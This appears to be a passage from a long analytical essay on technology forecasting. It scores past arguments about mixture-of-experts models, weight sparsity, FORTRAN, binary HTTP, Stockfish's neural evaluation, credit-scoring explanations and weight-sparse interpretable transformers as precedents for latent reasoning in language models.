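In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) dealt with these problems by simplifying the design. The 2017 work had suggested that a router needed to compare at least two experts per token to learn, but the Switch Transformer used only one, which reduced both computation and communication. New training methods made its training more stable. It trained up to seven times as fast as a comparable dense model on the same computing resources, and the largest version had over a trillion parameters. Memory remained a problem, but these results made it hard to argue that sparse models couldn't be trained at scale.

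### A scaling law with a ceiling

Clark and colleagues tested whether the advantage would last as models grew. They trained 168 models, including dense ones for comparison, with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts. Of the three routing methods they tried, the best was a learned router with an extra step that evened out the load across experts. Sparse models did better at every size, but the gain shrank as the models grew. With the best routing method, using ten times as many experts cut the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 8% in the smallest models and 4% in the largest.

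They described this pattern with a scaling law, a formula fitted to small models that predicts how larger ones will do. Leaving out a correction for very low and very high numbers of experts, it is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d,

where L is the loss, N the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. Adding experts changes log L at a rate of b + c log N. For the best method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009. The rate is negative for small models, so experts reduce the loss, but it rises with N and reaches zero when log N = 0.108 / 0.009 = 12. At that point, a model has a trillion active parameters, and more experts no longer help. With unrounded coefficients, Clark and colleagues put the limit at 937 billion. For the other two methods, it was 85 billion and 83 billion.

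The largest model behind this estimate was about 700 times smaller than the limit, and the result is very sensitive to c. The limit would fall to about 230 billion if c were 0.0095 and rise to 5 trillion if c were 0.0085. All three values of c round to about 0.009. Clark and colleagues warned that small errors could move the limit by orders of magnitude and that it would probably be higher for models trained on more text. They also trained one sparse model with 7 billion active parameters, which still clearly beat its dense equivalent.

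They considered their results good news for sparsity and hoped others would adopt it sooner. But someone who took the formula at face value could reasonably have expected dense models to catch up as budgets grew. A 2021 study by Artetxe and colleagues had also found that the gap narrowed with size.

### Which assumption broke

Two years later, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, concluded the opposite, that the advantage of sparse models grows with the compute budget. Clark and colleagues had trained all their main models on 130 billion tokens, whatever the model's size, and had made every expert as large as the feed-forward network it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues questioned both choices.

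Smaller experts give the router more freedom. A router that picks one of 64 experts has 64 options. If the designers cut each expert in half and let the router pick two, the token uses as many parameters as before, but there are now 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 possible pairs. Krajewski and colleagues call the number of pieces the granularity, G. After more than 100 training runs, on models of up to 3.7 billion parameters in total, they proposed the formula

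L = c + (g / G^γ + a) / N^α + b / D^β,

where N is now the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term shrinks as the model grows or its experts get finer, and the last one shrinks with more training. They fitted a version without G to dense models.

The table applies their formulas to three models with 7 billion active parameters, all trained on 138 billion tokens.

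| Design | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| Dense | 2.43 |
| Sparse, 64 times the feed-forward parameters, full-size experts | 2.15 |
| The same, with each expert cut into 32 pieces | 2.06 |

About three quarters of the improvement comes from having experts at all, and the rest comes from making them smaller, so expert size can't be the main reason for the reversal.

Training length seems more important. In the fitted formulas, ten times as much text reduces the last term by 29% in a sparse model and 25% in a dense one. Clark and colleagues had found weak evidence of the same pattern. When they trained their smallest models on four times as much text, the loss fell by 0.05 without experts and by 0.07 with 512 experts. The difference between these two reductions is only about as large as the one they normally treated as meaningful.

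Krajewski and colleagues attribute the earlier result to growing models without training them longer, which leaves both designs badly undertrained but hurts dense models less. This seems plausible, but their own formulas don't reproduce the result. For a trillion active parameters and 130 billion tokens, the formulas give a loss of 1.73 for a sparse model with full-size experts and 2.01 for a dense one, so the sparse model is still better.

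The shape of the earlier formula probably contributed as well. In it, the benefit of experts falls linearly as log N grows, so it has to cross zero at some point. The real benefit might instead shrink and then level off. Tests on models with up to 1.3 billion active parameters couldn't show which would happen at 900 billion.

Later work supports the reversal. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists training data and expert size among the variables that the law of Clark and colleagues omits. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that greater sparsity lowered the achievable loss at all five computing budgets examined, though the best design for a given amount of arithmetic isn't necessarily best for a given cluster of chips. The benefits of sparsity may still have limits. According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture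 Optimization* (2026), a 2022 study by Zoph and colleagues found that they fell sharply beyond 256 experts. Kimi K3 has 896 routed experts per layer but uses 16 at a time, so its ratio of available to chosen experts is only 56 to 1.

Nobody has tested the limit of 937 billion, because no known open model comes close to that many active parameters. But the expectation that dense models would catch up as budgets grew failed. A forecast for latent reasoning could fail in the same way if it relied on small models that all trained for the same length of time.

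### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Meta still preferred a dense design in July 2024. Its largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, all active, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says the company chose a dense transformer over a mixture of experts "to maximize training stability". The choice was cautious, since a failure late in a training run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would have wasted a great deal of computing.

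Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 37 billion active. It made neither of the choices that Krajewski and colleagues had questioned. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, 114 times as many as the models of Clark and colleagues, and its experts were small, with 44 million parameters each according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). Each token uses eight routed experts and one shared expert that is always on. Together these nine have exactly as many parameters as the ordinary feed-forward step in each of the model's first three layers.

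In DeepSeek's own tests, the DeepSeek-V3 base model did much better than Llama 3.1 405B on multilingual, coding and mathematical benchmarks (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many as Llama, at the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token. The training was "remarkably stable", according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), and took 2.8 million chip-hours and cost about $5.5 million.

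DeepSeek trained a sparse model of this size without trouble, which is strong evidence against the stability objection. The comparison with Llama is weaker evidence of how much compute sparsity saves, because DeepSeek also used different training data, a different attention design and less precise arithmetic, and had five more months to learn from others. Krajewski and colleagues had predicted that sparsity would reduce compute by a factor of more than 40 for budgets above 10²⁵ operations. The comparison suggests a smaller saving, even with DeepSeek's other improvements included.

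Meta changed its mind within nine months. In April 2025 it introduced Llama 4, its first models with a mixture of experts, saying the design gave higher quality for a fixed training budget. According to Lockwood's *llama 4*, Meta abandoned the largest version, Behemoth, which was to have 288 billion active parameters, because it performed poorly. There was no dense Behemoth to compare it with, so its failure is weak evidence against sparsity. Meta's next large open model, Muse Spark Open, was also sparse.

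### What open models use in 2026

The table compares these models with some of the largest open models of 2026. Most of the figures come from Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
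| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% |

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 75 sparse models. Those with more than 500 billion parameters activate between 2.9% and 10% of their parameters for each token. The largest dense model in the gallery released from September to November 2026 has 33 billion parameters. Some of the newest sparse models also loop through some of their layers more than once. The makers of the best closed models publish much less about their designs, so these figures cover only part of the market.

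Dense models have survived at small sizes, where memory is often scarcer than computing power. At two bytes per parameter, a 33-billion-parameter model needs 66 gigabytes of memory whether it is dense or sparse, even if the sparse one does only as much arithmetic as a much smaller model. But sparse models compete at small sizes too, including some with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Engineers worked on the problems behind the old objections to sparse networks. Kimi K3's developers say in *Kimi K3开放日*, a notice on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, that they used a new balancing method to keep training stable. They also wrote a software library to keep communication between chips efficient when some experts are busier than others. Companies took on this extra work because it cost less than sparse networks saved.

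### Sparse weights and the hardware lottery

Designers can also make a network sparse by setting individual weights to zero. If 90% of the weights are zero, the network in theory needs only a tenth of the multiplications. But graphics chips get their speed from multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once. Suppose a chip works on blocks of 16 by 16 weights and the zeros are scattered at random. It can skip a block only if all 256 weights are zero, and the chance of that is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion. So the chip still does nearly all the original multiplications, about 90% of them by zero.

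Software can instead store only the remaining weights, together with their positions. If a position takes as much space as a weight, the network shrinks to a fifth of its size rather than a tenth. The chip also has to gather numbers from scattered places, which is slow. A mixture of experts avoids both problems because it skips whole experts, and each expert that runs is an ordinary dense network.

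*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas that don't suit them. Weight sparsity is a good example of such an idea. It might have competed with mixtures of experts on a chip that could skip single zeros efficiently, though nobody can say whether it would have won. Researchers have since returned to it to build networks that people can understand more easily.

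The success of a latent reasoning method also depends partly on how well it suits existing chips. Looped models suit them better than models that pass hidden states from token to token, which are harder to train in parallel. Savings counted in operations or tokens may therefore overstate what a company would save in practice.

### Do experts have subjects?

The gains from sparsity don't depend on each part of the network, or "expert", handling its own subject, such as chemistry or French. The word suggests such a division, which would make a sparse model easier to read than a dense one. One of the three methods that Clark and colleagues tested for choosing an expert doesn't use the token's meaning. It divides the token's number in the vocabulary by the number of experts and uses the remainder to choose one. With 64 experts, tokens 5, 69 and 133 all go to the same expert, whether or not they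 have anything in common. Models that used this method still beat dense ones, although learned routers did better.

Learned routers may assign tokens to experts by subject to some extent, but load balancing works against this, because the experts have to share the tokens about equally and some subjects are more common than others in the training text. Companies adopted sparse models for reasons other than readability.

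### Scoring the arguments

In the table, the market is open language models with more than 100 billion parameters at the end of 2026. Clark and colleagues appear twice because their practical advice and their extrapolation implied different outcomes.

| Argument | Direction | Date | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer and colleagues: experts add capacity at little extra cost | Right | None given | Right, though in transformers rather than the older networks they used | Well supported |
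| Sceptics: memory, communication and instability make sparsity impractical | Wrong | None given | Wrong | Real costs, but smaller than the savings |
| Clark and colleagues: sparsity is worth adopting | Right | None given | Partly right; later models used smaller experts and more of them per token | Well supported |
| Their formula, extrapolated: dense models catch up | Wrong so far | None; it gave a size | Wrong | Depended on a fixed training length and an uncertain curve |
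| Krajewski and colleagues: the advantage grows with the budget | Right so far | None given | Right about small experts | Mostly supported; the size of the saving is uncertain |
| Meta in 2024: dense models train more reliably | Wrong | None given | Wrong | Reasonable at the time, but DeepSeek-V3 trained stably |
| Advocates of weight sparsity: fewer weights mean less work | Wrong | None given | Wrong; whole experts were skipped instead | Right about arithmetic, wrong about chips |

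Meta's argument is the hardest to score because the company was deciding how to train one model safely, and Llama 3 did train successfully. The argument counts as wrong here only because it implied that large models should stay dense. None of the advocates gave a date, which a forecaster would have needed. About eight years passed between the 2017 paper and Meta's switch, and for most of that time, a bet on dense models for the following year would have done well.

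## Cases in which readability itself was at stake

Readability was at most a side issue in the contests over analog computers, RISC processors and sparse networks. Some engineers liked to watch an analog circuit at work and some programmers read machine code, but other advantages decided the outcomes, so these contests give little evidence of how much efficiency people will give up to keep a system readable.

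Five other cases test this more directly: an early programming language, the protocols that carry web pages, a chess engine, credit scoring and an experimental kind of language model. In each, it matters how large the efficiency gap was, whether a buyer or a law required readability, and whether people had an exact decoder. An exact decoder is a tool that recovers from the efficient form everything people would have learned from the readable one. The five cases aren't a random sample, because people rarely record a loss of readability that they don't mind.

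### FORTRAN and hand-written machine code

Before 1954, almost all programmers wrote in machine code or assembly language. Some "automatic programming" systems let them write in an easier form but slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, according to *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981). John Backus led the IBM team that built FORTRAN, a language in which scientists could write something close to ordinary algebra. He recalls that the slow systems had convinced programmers that nobody could automate efficient programming. Computers were so expensive to run that programmers used every available trick to make their programs fast enough to justify the cost (Backus, 1976).

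FORTRAN was meant for a new machine, the IBM 704, whose speed made the problem harder. Programs on older machines spent most of their running time on subroutines for floating-point arithmetic (calculation with numbers such as 3.7 or 0.002), so inefficient bookkeeping hardly mattered. The 704 did this arithmetic in its circuits, about ten times as fast. Suppose a program on an older machine spent 90 seconds on arithmetic and 10 on bookkeeping. Doubling the bookkeeping would add 10% to the running time. On the 704, the arithmetic would take only 9 seconds, so the same extra 10 seconds would add more than 50%.

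Backus's team believed that FORTRAN would be in serious danger if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. We can roughly check this using his figures. Programmers cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If programmers cost the same as the computer and debugging took half its time, $100 paid for $50 of programmers' time, $25 of debugging runs and $25 of useful runs. FORTRAN eventually cut the cost of programming and debugging to about a quarter of what it had been. The table shows what the same work would then have cost, ignoring the time needed to translate the programs.

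| Speed of compiled programs | Debugging takes half of machine time | Debugging takes a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Same as hand-written | $44 | $53 |
| Half | $75 | $94 |
| One fifth | $169 | $216 |

At half speed, FORTRAN would still have saved perhaps only 6% on average, and it would have lost money on long-running programs. At the speed of the older systems, it would have cost almost everyone more than it saved. The team was therefore right to treat efficiency as the main problem.

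Much of their work went into details such as finding a number in a table. If a table has 20 rows and the computer stores it column by column, the entry in row I and column J is 20 × (J − 1) + (I − 1) places from the start. A simple compiler would do this multiplication every time, but a good programmer would notice that the next entry in the same row is 20 places further on and add 20 instead. FORTRAN's compiler did the same whenever a loop statement controlled the row and column numbers.

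FORTRAN's results won over the sceptics. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reports that users found compiled programs about as fast as hand-written ones. The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and kept careful records, found that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN. IBM released the system in April 1957, and by the autumn of 1958 it was producing more than half the machine instructions for the 66 IBM 704s at some 60 sites. At General Motors' research laboratories, it came to be used for virtually all computing, according to George Ryckman, who helped introduce it there. When asked why FORTRAN was accepted so quickly, Backus said the reason was mainly economic (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*).

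Programmers lost some ability to follow the machine code. In a 1978 talk, printed as *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus recalled that the compiler rearranged programs so radically that his team sometimes suspected an error, studied the code and found it correct. Programmers could accept this loss, as they could with later compilers, because they still had the source code.

FORTRAN was a real victory for a readable form, but it doesn't show that people will give up much speed for readability. Programmers adopted it once its programs ran almost as fast as hand-written assembly code, and it also saved them a great deal of labour. Readable reasoning in language models offers no similar saving, because the model produces the reasoning whether or not people can read it.

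### Text and binary on the web

HTTP is the protocol that browsers use to request pages and servers use to return them. In HTTP/1.1, the request line and the headers, which carry details such as the preferred language, are plain text that anyone can read as it crosses the network. HTTP/2, published in May 2015, puts this information into binary frames. http.dev's *HTTP/2* notes that the methods, status codes and header fields stayed the same and only their packaging changed.

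Under HTTP/2, the browser and the server both have a table of common header entries, and entry 2 is GET, the most common request method. To specify GET, the browser sends the single byte 10000010. The first bit marks a table lookup and the other seven are the number 2 in binary, so anyone with the table can recover the method exactly.

Engineers designing HTTP 2.0 argued about giving up text. In *The use of binary data in any part of HTTP 2.0* (2013), a thread on the working group's mailing list, a participant named Pablo objected that binary data would make the headers very difficult to "see". Willy Tarreau replied that he loved reading HTTP but that people probably read only about one request in a billion. He had tried to design a text-based version and given up. David Morris added that a plug-in to display the binary data as text for debugging wouldn't be hard to write.

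Bray (2013) accepted that a large enough gain in performance would justify a binary format, but asked how large the gain was. James Snell gave a provisional figure of about 50% less header overhead, even without compression. Nottingham (2013) added that binary messages are easier for software to parse, which saves memory and processing, though these savings are harder to measure. He thought a text format was worth having only if it didn't make the protocol worse, but insisted that engineers would need excellent tools for analysing traffic if the format were binary.

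HTTP/2's binary format arrived together with other improvements, so it is unclear how much the format itself contributed to speed. HTTP/2 grew out of SPDY, a Google experiment that aimed to halve page load times. Google reported pages loading up to 55% faster in laboratory tests, according to O'Reilly's account of the project. But SPDY also compressed headers and sent several requests at once over one connection. A text protocol could have done some of this, though Nottingham expected considerable drawbacks.

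Binary versions of HTTP have largely replaced the text-based HTTP/1.1. The share of home pages that load over HTTP/1.1 fell from about half in 2020 to 34% in 2022 and 21–22% in 2024, according to HTTP Archive. HTTP/3, which is binary like HTTP/2, became a formal standard in June 2022, according to Belson and Pardue's *Examining HTTP/3 usage one year on* (2023). When 24.5% of websites used HTTP/3, the Internet Society wrote in *New Web Protocol Reaches Milestone* that it expected use to rise very quickly until HTTP/3 carried most web traffic. By April 2026, 39.1% of websites used it, according to W3Techs' *Usage of HTTP/3 as site element broken down by markup languages* (2026). That figure counts sites that offer HTTP/3 rather than traffic, but growth seems to have been slower than "very quickly" implied. InfoQ (2025) reports that requests over HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 both rose only slightly that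 year on Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites.

Adoption of a new format depends heavily on the companies that run the servers. In March 2026, 87.3% of sites on Cloudflare's server software used HTTP/3, compared with 13.5% on Nginx and 2.4% on Apache, according to W3Techs. A few large companies could therefore move much of the web to a new format while everyone else kept the old one.

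Developers who had debugged HTTP by looking at the raw text lost a convenience but little information. In *http2 explained*, Daniel Stenberg, who created the command-line tool curl, advises them to use curl or Wireshark, a program that records network traffic and can display HTTP/2 frames in readable form. These tools need the keys to read encrypted traffic, just as they would if the encrypted messages were text. A header may also refer back to one sent earlier on the same connection, so a recording that starts too late may lack information needed to decode it. With the keys and a complete recording, the tools can decode the traffic exactly.

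In *HTTP 2.0 marks the end of an era*, Haldar wrote that the designers of the early web had used some machine resources to make it readable to people, and that the web had since grown too large for this to be worthwhile. The same argument could apply to reasoning text, since people read very little of what language models write. But monitoring software can read all of it, and AI companies can't decode hidden states the way engineers can decode binary network traffic with Wireshark.

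### A chess engine's judgement

Stockfish, a free program and one of the world's strongest chess engines, went from a readable form to one without an exact decoder. It looks ahead through millions of positions and uses an evaluation function to estimate which side is better in the positions where it stops. For years, people wrote this function by hand as a sum of terms for things such as pieces, pawn structure, mobility and king safety, and Stockfish could print the terms in a table. If White was ahead by 0.8 pawns, a user could see that, say, 0.5 came from mobility and 0.3 from king safety.

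Neural networks could judge positions better, but they seemed too slow for an engine that evaluated so many positions on an ordinary processor. In 2018 the Japanese programmer Yu Nasu proposed a solution for shogi, a game related to chess. His design, NNUE, has a large first layer that the engine can update instead of recalculating. In the first version Stockfish used, this layer had 41,024 possible inputs, most of which represented one piece on one square together with the position of a king. Each input had 256 weights, for a total of about 10.5 million. But an ordinary move takes a piece off one square and puts it on another, so the engine only has to subtract one set of 256 weights and add another. It does this once from each player's point of view, and recalculates more when a king moves.

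Stockfish's developers added the network in August 2020. In their tests, it made the engine stronger by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A player with a 90-point advantage should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−90/400)) = 0.63,

or 63 points from 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. This was a very large gain for a single change to a program that was already so strong.

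For a while, Stockfish's developers kept both the hand-written evaluation and the neural networks. The program used the hand-written evaluation, which was faster, in very one-sided positions, where precision mattered less. As the networks improved, the old code contributed less, and the developers deleted it in July 2023. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without it.

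Stockfish can still print a partial explanation. To estimate what a knight is worth in a given position, it removes the knight, runs the network again and reports the change in score. This shows how much the score depends on the knight, but not whether the knight matters because it attacks the enemy king or because it blocks a dangerous pawn. The old table showed such reasons directly because it listed the terms used to calculate the score.

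Players and teachers who used those terms lost an explanation, and developers could no longer correct a particular piece of chess knowledge by editing a line of code. None of them could insist on keeping the old form, and few would have preferred a weaker engine. The developers also had an excellent substitute for reading the evaluation, since they could play tens of thousands of games between two versions and count the results.

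The search around the network is still hand-written, and Stockfish still prints the line of moves it expects. Its developers gave up readability only inside the steps, so the design resembles a language model that reasons in text, where the steps are readable but the calculation inside them is not. The case is a strong precedent for abandoning a readable component when tests can measure everything users care about. It is a weaker precedent for language models, because a good test score doesn't show that a model has no aims its users would object to.

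### Reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States can't rely on test results alone. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons or say that the applicant may ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the law, the lender must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The reasons must be the main ones that led to the decision, and the lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

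The rule doesn't require the lender to use or disclose a readable model. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it lets the lender leave out how or why a factor counted against them. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, issued guidance that lenders couldn't use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for failing to give accurate reasons. That duty comes from the law and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the guidance.

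A traditional scorecard makes this easy. Suppose a lender awards points for three factors:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average applicant's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 90 | 150 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Current debt | 100 | 110 | 10 |

The lender can list the factors in this order, with payment history as the main reason. The commentary accepts this method and also allows a comparison with applicants who only just passed. Because the total is the sum of the points, the reasons come directly from the calculation.

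The answer may be less clear for a more complex model. For example, a model might give every applicant 100 points except those with both a short credit history and high debt, who get 40. Fixing either problem would restore all 60 points, so either factor could account for the full difference. A common method, the Shapley value, averages each factor's effect over every possible order of adding the factors, which here assigns 30 points to each. This is a reasonable convention, but the split isn't part of the model, and another method might divide the points differently. When a model has hundreds of interacting factors, the choice of method can affect which four reasons the applicant receives.

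The measured efficiency gap between opaque and readable models depends on whether both use the same data. According to results the CFPB published in 2019, a machine-learning model used by the online lender Upstart approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower for those it approved. But Upstart's model also used extra information, such as education and employment, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the more complex model itself. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, all the entrants used the same data. A team from Duke University submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as the opaque ones it had tried. If this is typical of such data, lenders lose little accuracy by using a model they can explain.

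Scorecards such as FICO's remain the standard in American consumer lending, though some lenders use machine learning with software that estimates the reasons for each decision. The law has probably helped scorecards, but so has their existing widespread use. Banks and investors have decades of records on how loans at each FICO score performed, and they would have to build up such records again for a new model.

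Applicants bear the harm if the reasons are wrong. Someone told that their debt was too high may spend a year paying it off even though the model's decision depended mainly on something else. Applicants don't choose the lender's model and couldn't have bargained individually for readability, so the law requires lenders to give them reasons. But it doesn't require a readable model, so a lender can comply by using an approximate decoder if the reasons it produces are accurate.

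### OpenAI's readable circuits

Of the five attempts at readability, a research project at OpenAI gave up the most computing efficiency. Chips save little work when the zeros in a network are scattered (see the discussion of sparse networks). In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) accepted this inefficiency to get models that people could understand. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was not zero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

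They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could do it, freezing every other part at its average activity so it could no longer respond to the input. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, which is good evidence that the model used it.

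A researcher can follow the entire calculation in the circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the place where the quoted text should end.

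Understanding another circuit exposed a fault in it. The model has to detect when a list is inside another list and so needs two closing brackets. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the same two brackets are among 40 tokens, the average is only 0.05 and the model predicts one. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would cause this error, and they did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

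A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, a far higher fraction than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If that ratio held for DeepSeek-V3, whose training cost about $5.5 million, a sparse, readable equivalent would cost between $550 million and $5.5 billion to train, and each answer would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. Gao and colleagues think some of this inefficiency can be removed, but they don't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones in ability. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Kimi K3 uses thousands of times as many for each token.

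The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to decode a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match a finished dense model, along with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's at every stage. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. The same method had a weaker effect on a second task. These results are promising but preliminary, and the translation is only approximate.

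Safety researchers have the most to lose if leading models stay unreadable, but they aren't the customers who pay for the computation. No leading company is known to have built its main model this way, and no law requires one to. Companies do place some value on understanding their models, as OpenAI's funding of this research shows, but even one that valued readability highly would find it hard to justify a hundredfold increase in cost.

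### When readability can safely go

The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Efficiency gap | Exact decoder | Who demanded readability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN | Older readable systems 5 to 10 times slower; FORTRAN about equal | Not needed; programmers kept the source | Employers, to save labour | Readable form produced over half of IBM 704 code by late 1958 |
| Web protocols | Binary roughly halved header overhead | Yes | Some developers | Binary used for 78–79% of home pages by 2024 |
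| Stockfish | About 90 Elo points | No | Nobody who could insist | Hand-written evaluation deleted in 2023 |
| Credit scoring | Small on the same data | Yes for scorecards, approximate for complex models | US law | Scorecards still standard, with some machine learning |
| Weight-sparse transformers | 100 to 1,000 times more computation | Approximate, for dense models | Researchers | Still experimental |

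The web is the only case in which people moved to an unreadable form and kept essentially all the information. They could do so because engineers had defined both forms and the rules for converting between them. Anyone can test a web decoder by encoding a known request, decoding it and comparing the result with the original. Latent reasoning has no written original, so researchers have to test their translations of it indirectly.

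An exact decoder makes it safe to give up readability, but Stockfish's developers gave it up without one. The gain was large, they could measure it reliably, and no outside party could object. An AI company considering latent reasoning might be in a similar position if it cared only about the quality of the answers. If customers or governments demanded to know how the model reached its answers, its position would be closer to a lender's. The company might still adopt latent reasoning and offer estimated explanations, as some lenders have done with machine learning.

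### Scoring the arguments

The table gives a score for each argument in its own market: IBM 704 programs in late 1958, web home pages in 2024, Stockfish in 2024, US consumer lending in 2026, and the leading language models at the end of 2026.

| Argument | Direction | Date | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in 1954: compiled programs can't match hand-written ones | Wrong | None given | Wrong | True of earlier systems |
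| Backus's team: compiled programs will run about as fast, so people will use them | Right | Wrong about when it would be ready | Right | Well supported |
| Pablo: HTTP should stay in text because people need to see it | Wrong | None given | Wrong | A real inconvenience, but tools could decode the binary |
| Tarreau and Morris: few people read HTTP, and tools can help those who do | Right | None given | Right | Well supported |
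| Nasu: a neural network can be fast enough for a conventional engine | Right | None given | Right; the search stayed hand-written | Well supported |
| Machine-learning lenders: opaque models can satisfy the law with estimated reasons | Partly right | None given | Partly right; scorecards remain standard | Unsettled; the estimates may be inaccurate |
| Gao and colleagues: weight-sparse models are unlikely to reach the frontier | Right so far | None given | No forecast | Supported by the measured cost |

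The lenders' argument is the hardest to judge because applicants can rarely check whether the reasons they receive are the real ones. Gao and colleagues had the easiest forecast to make because their own measurements already showed a gap of at least a hundredfold.

Backus's team was right about the outcome that mattered most but predicted the work involved poorly. In 1954 they wrote that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", but it didn't. Backus later admitted that their forecast of its speed had rested more on faith than on knowledge. In late 1954 and early 1955, they told customers the compiler would be ready in about six months, and they repeated that estimate until they finished it more than two years later.

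## Which kinds of argument predicted the winner

The contests so far supply 27 scored arguments, and 21 of them fall into five kinds. The table counts how each kind did.

| Kind of argument | Direction | Date | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or mathematical limit (5) | 1 right, 4 wrong | 1 given, too early | 1 right, 4 wrong | 1 explained the advantage; 2 held only for older machines; 2 probably mistaken |
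| Measured or calculated gain (8) | 4 right, 4 wrong | 1 given, too early; 1 right, but only about the next chips | 2 right, 2 partly right, 3 wrong, 1 no forecast | All had a real basis, but 4 of the advantages did not last or did not work on real chips |
| Fit with existing hardware and training methods (3) | 1 right, 2 wrong | None given | 1 right, 2 wrong | 1 well supported; 2 concerned real obstacles that engineers overcame |
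| Installed base (1) | Right | None given | Right | Well supported |
| Ease of understanding or use (4) | 2 right, 2 wrong | 1 given, too early | 1 right, 2 partly right, 1 wrong | 1 well supported; 1 wrong; 2 concerned real benefits that people could get another way |

The six arguments left out include Mauchly and Eckert's case for one flexible machine and the reply to the case for RISC. The reply made no forecast.

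Nine of the 21 arguments were right about direction. This total means little, because the cases deliberately include advocates on both sides, so at least one side had to be wrong. The reasons the other twelve failed are more useful. Ten of them contained a point that was true at the time, so checking whether an argument is true is not enough to predict whether its side will win.

Only four of the 27 advocates gave a date for the outcome they expected, and all four were too early.

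### Testing each rule

Measured gains predicted the winner when they lasted and buyers could switch easily. All four correct arguments of this kind concern neural networks, where switching is easier because companies often train new ones from scratch. Analog computers and RISC chips also had real speed advantages, but digital computers caught up with analog ones and Intel copied what made RISC fast. Weight sparsity is the strongest counterexample, since it greatly reduced the arithmetic needed and had no installed base to overcome, yet failed because networks didn't run faster on the chips. A forecaster should therefore measure a gain in time or money on the hardware that people will use.

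A design can win even if it suits existing chips poorly. The strongest example is mixtures of experts, which won despite needing more memory and more communication than dense models with the same number of active parameters. When a design fits existing chips poorly, it is better to subtract the resulting inefficiency from its savings than to rule it out.

Arguments that a design faced a fixed limit were the worst at predicting the winner. Von Neumann's was the exception, because it rested on how analog and digital machines represent numbers, a difference that better parts could not remove. The others assumed that patterns in the machines or measurements of the day would continue: gearwheels would never handle continuous quantities, compilers would always be slow, RISC would stay near one instruction per cycle, and the benefit of experts would shrink to nothing. Even a sound limit matters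 only if users run into it, and neural networks often need so few digits that von Neumann's argument hardly applies to them.

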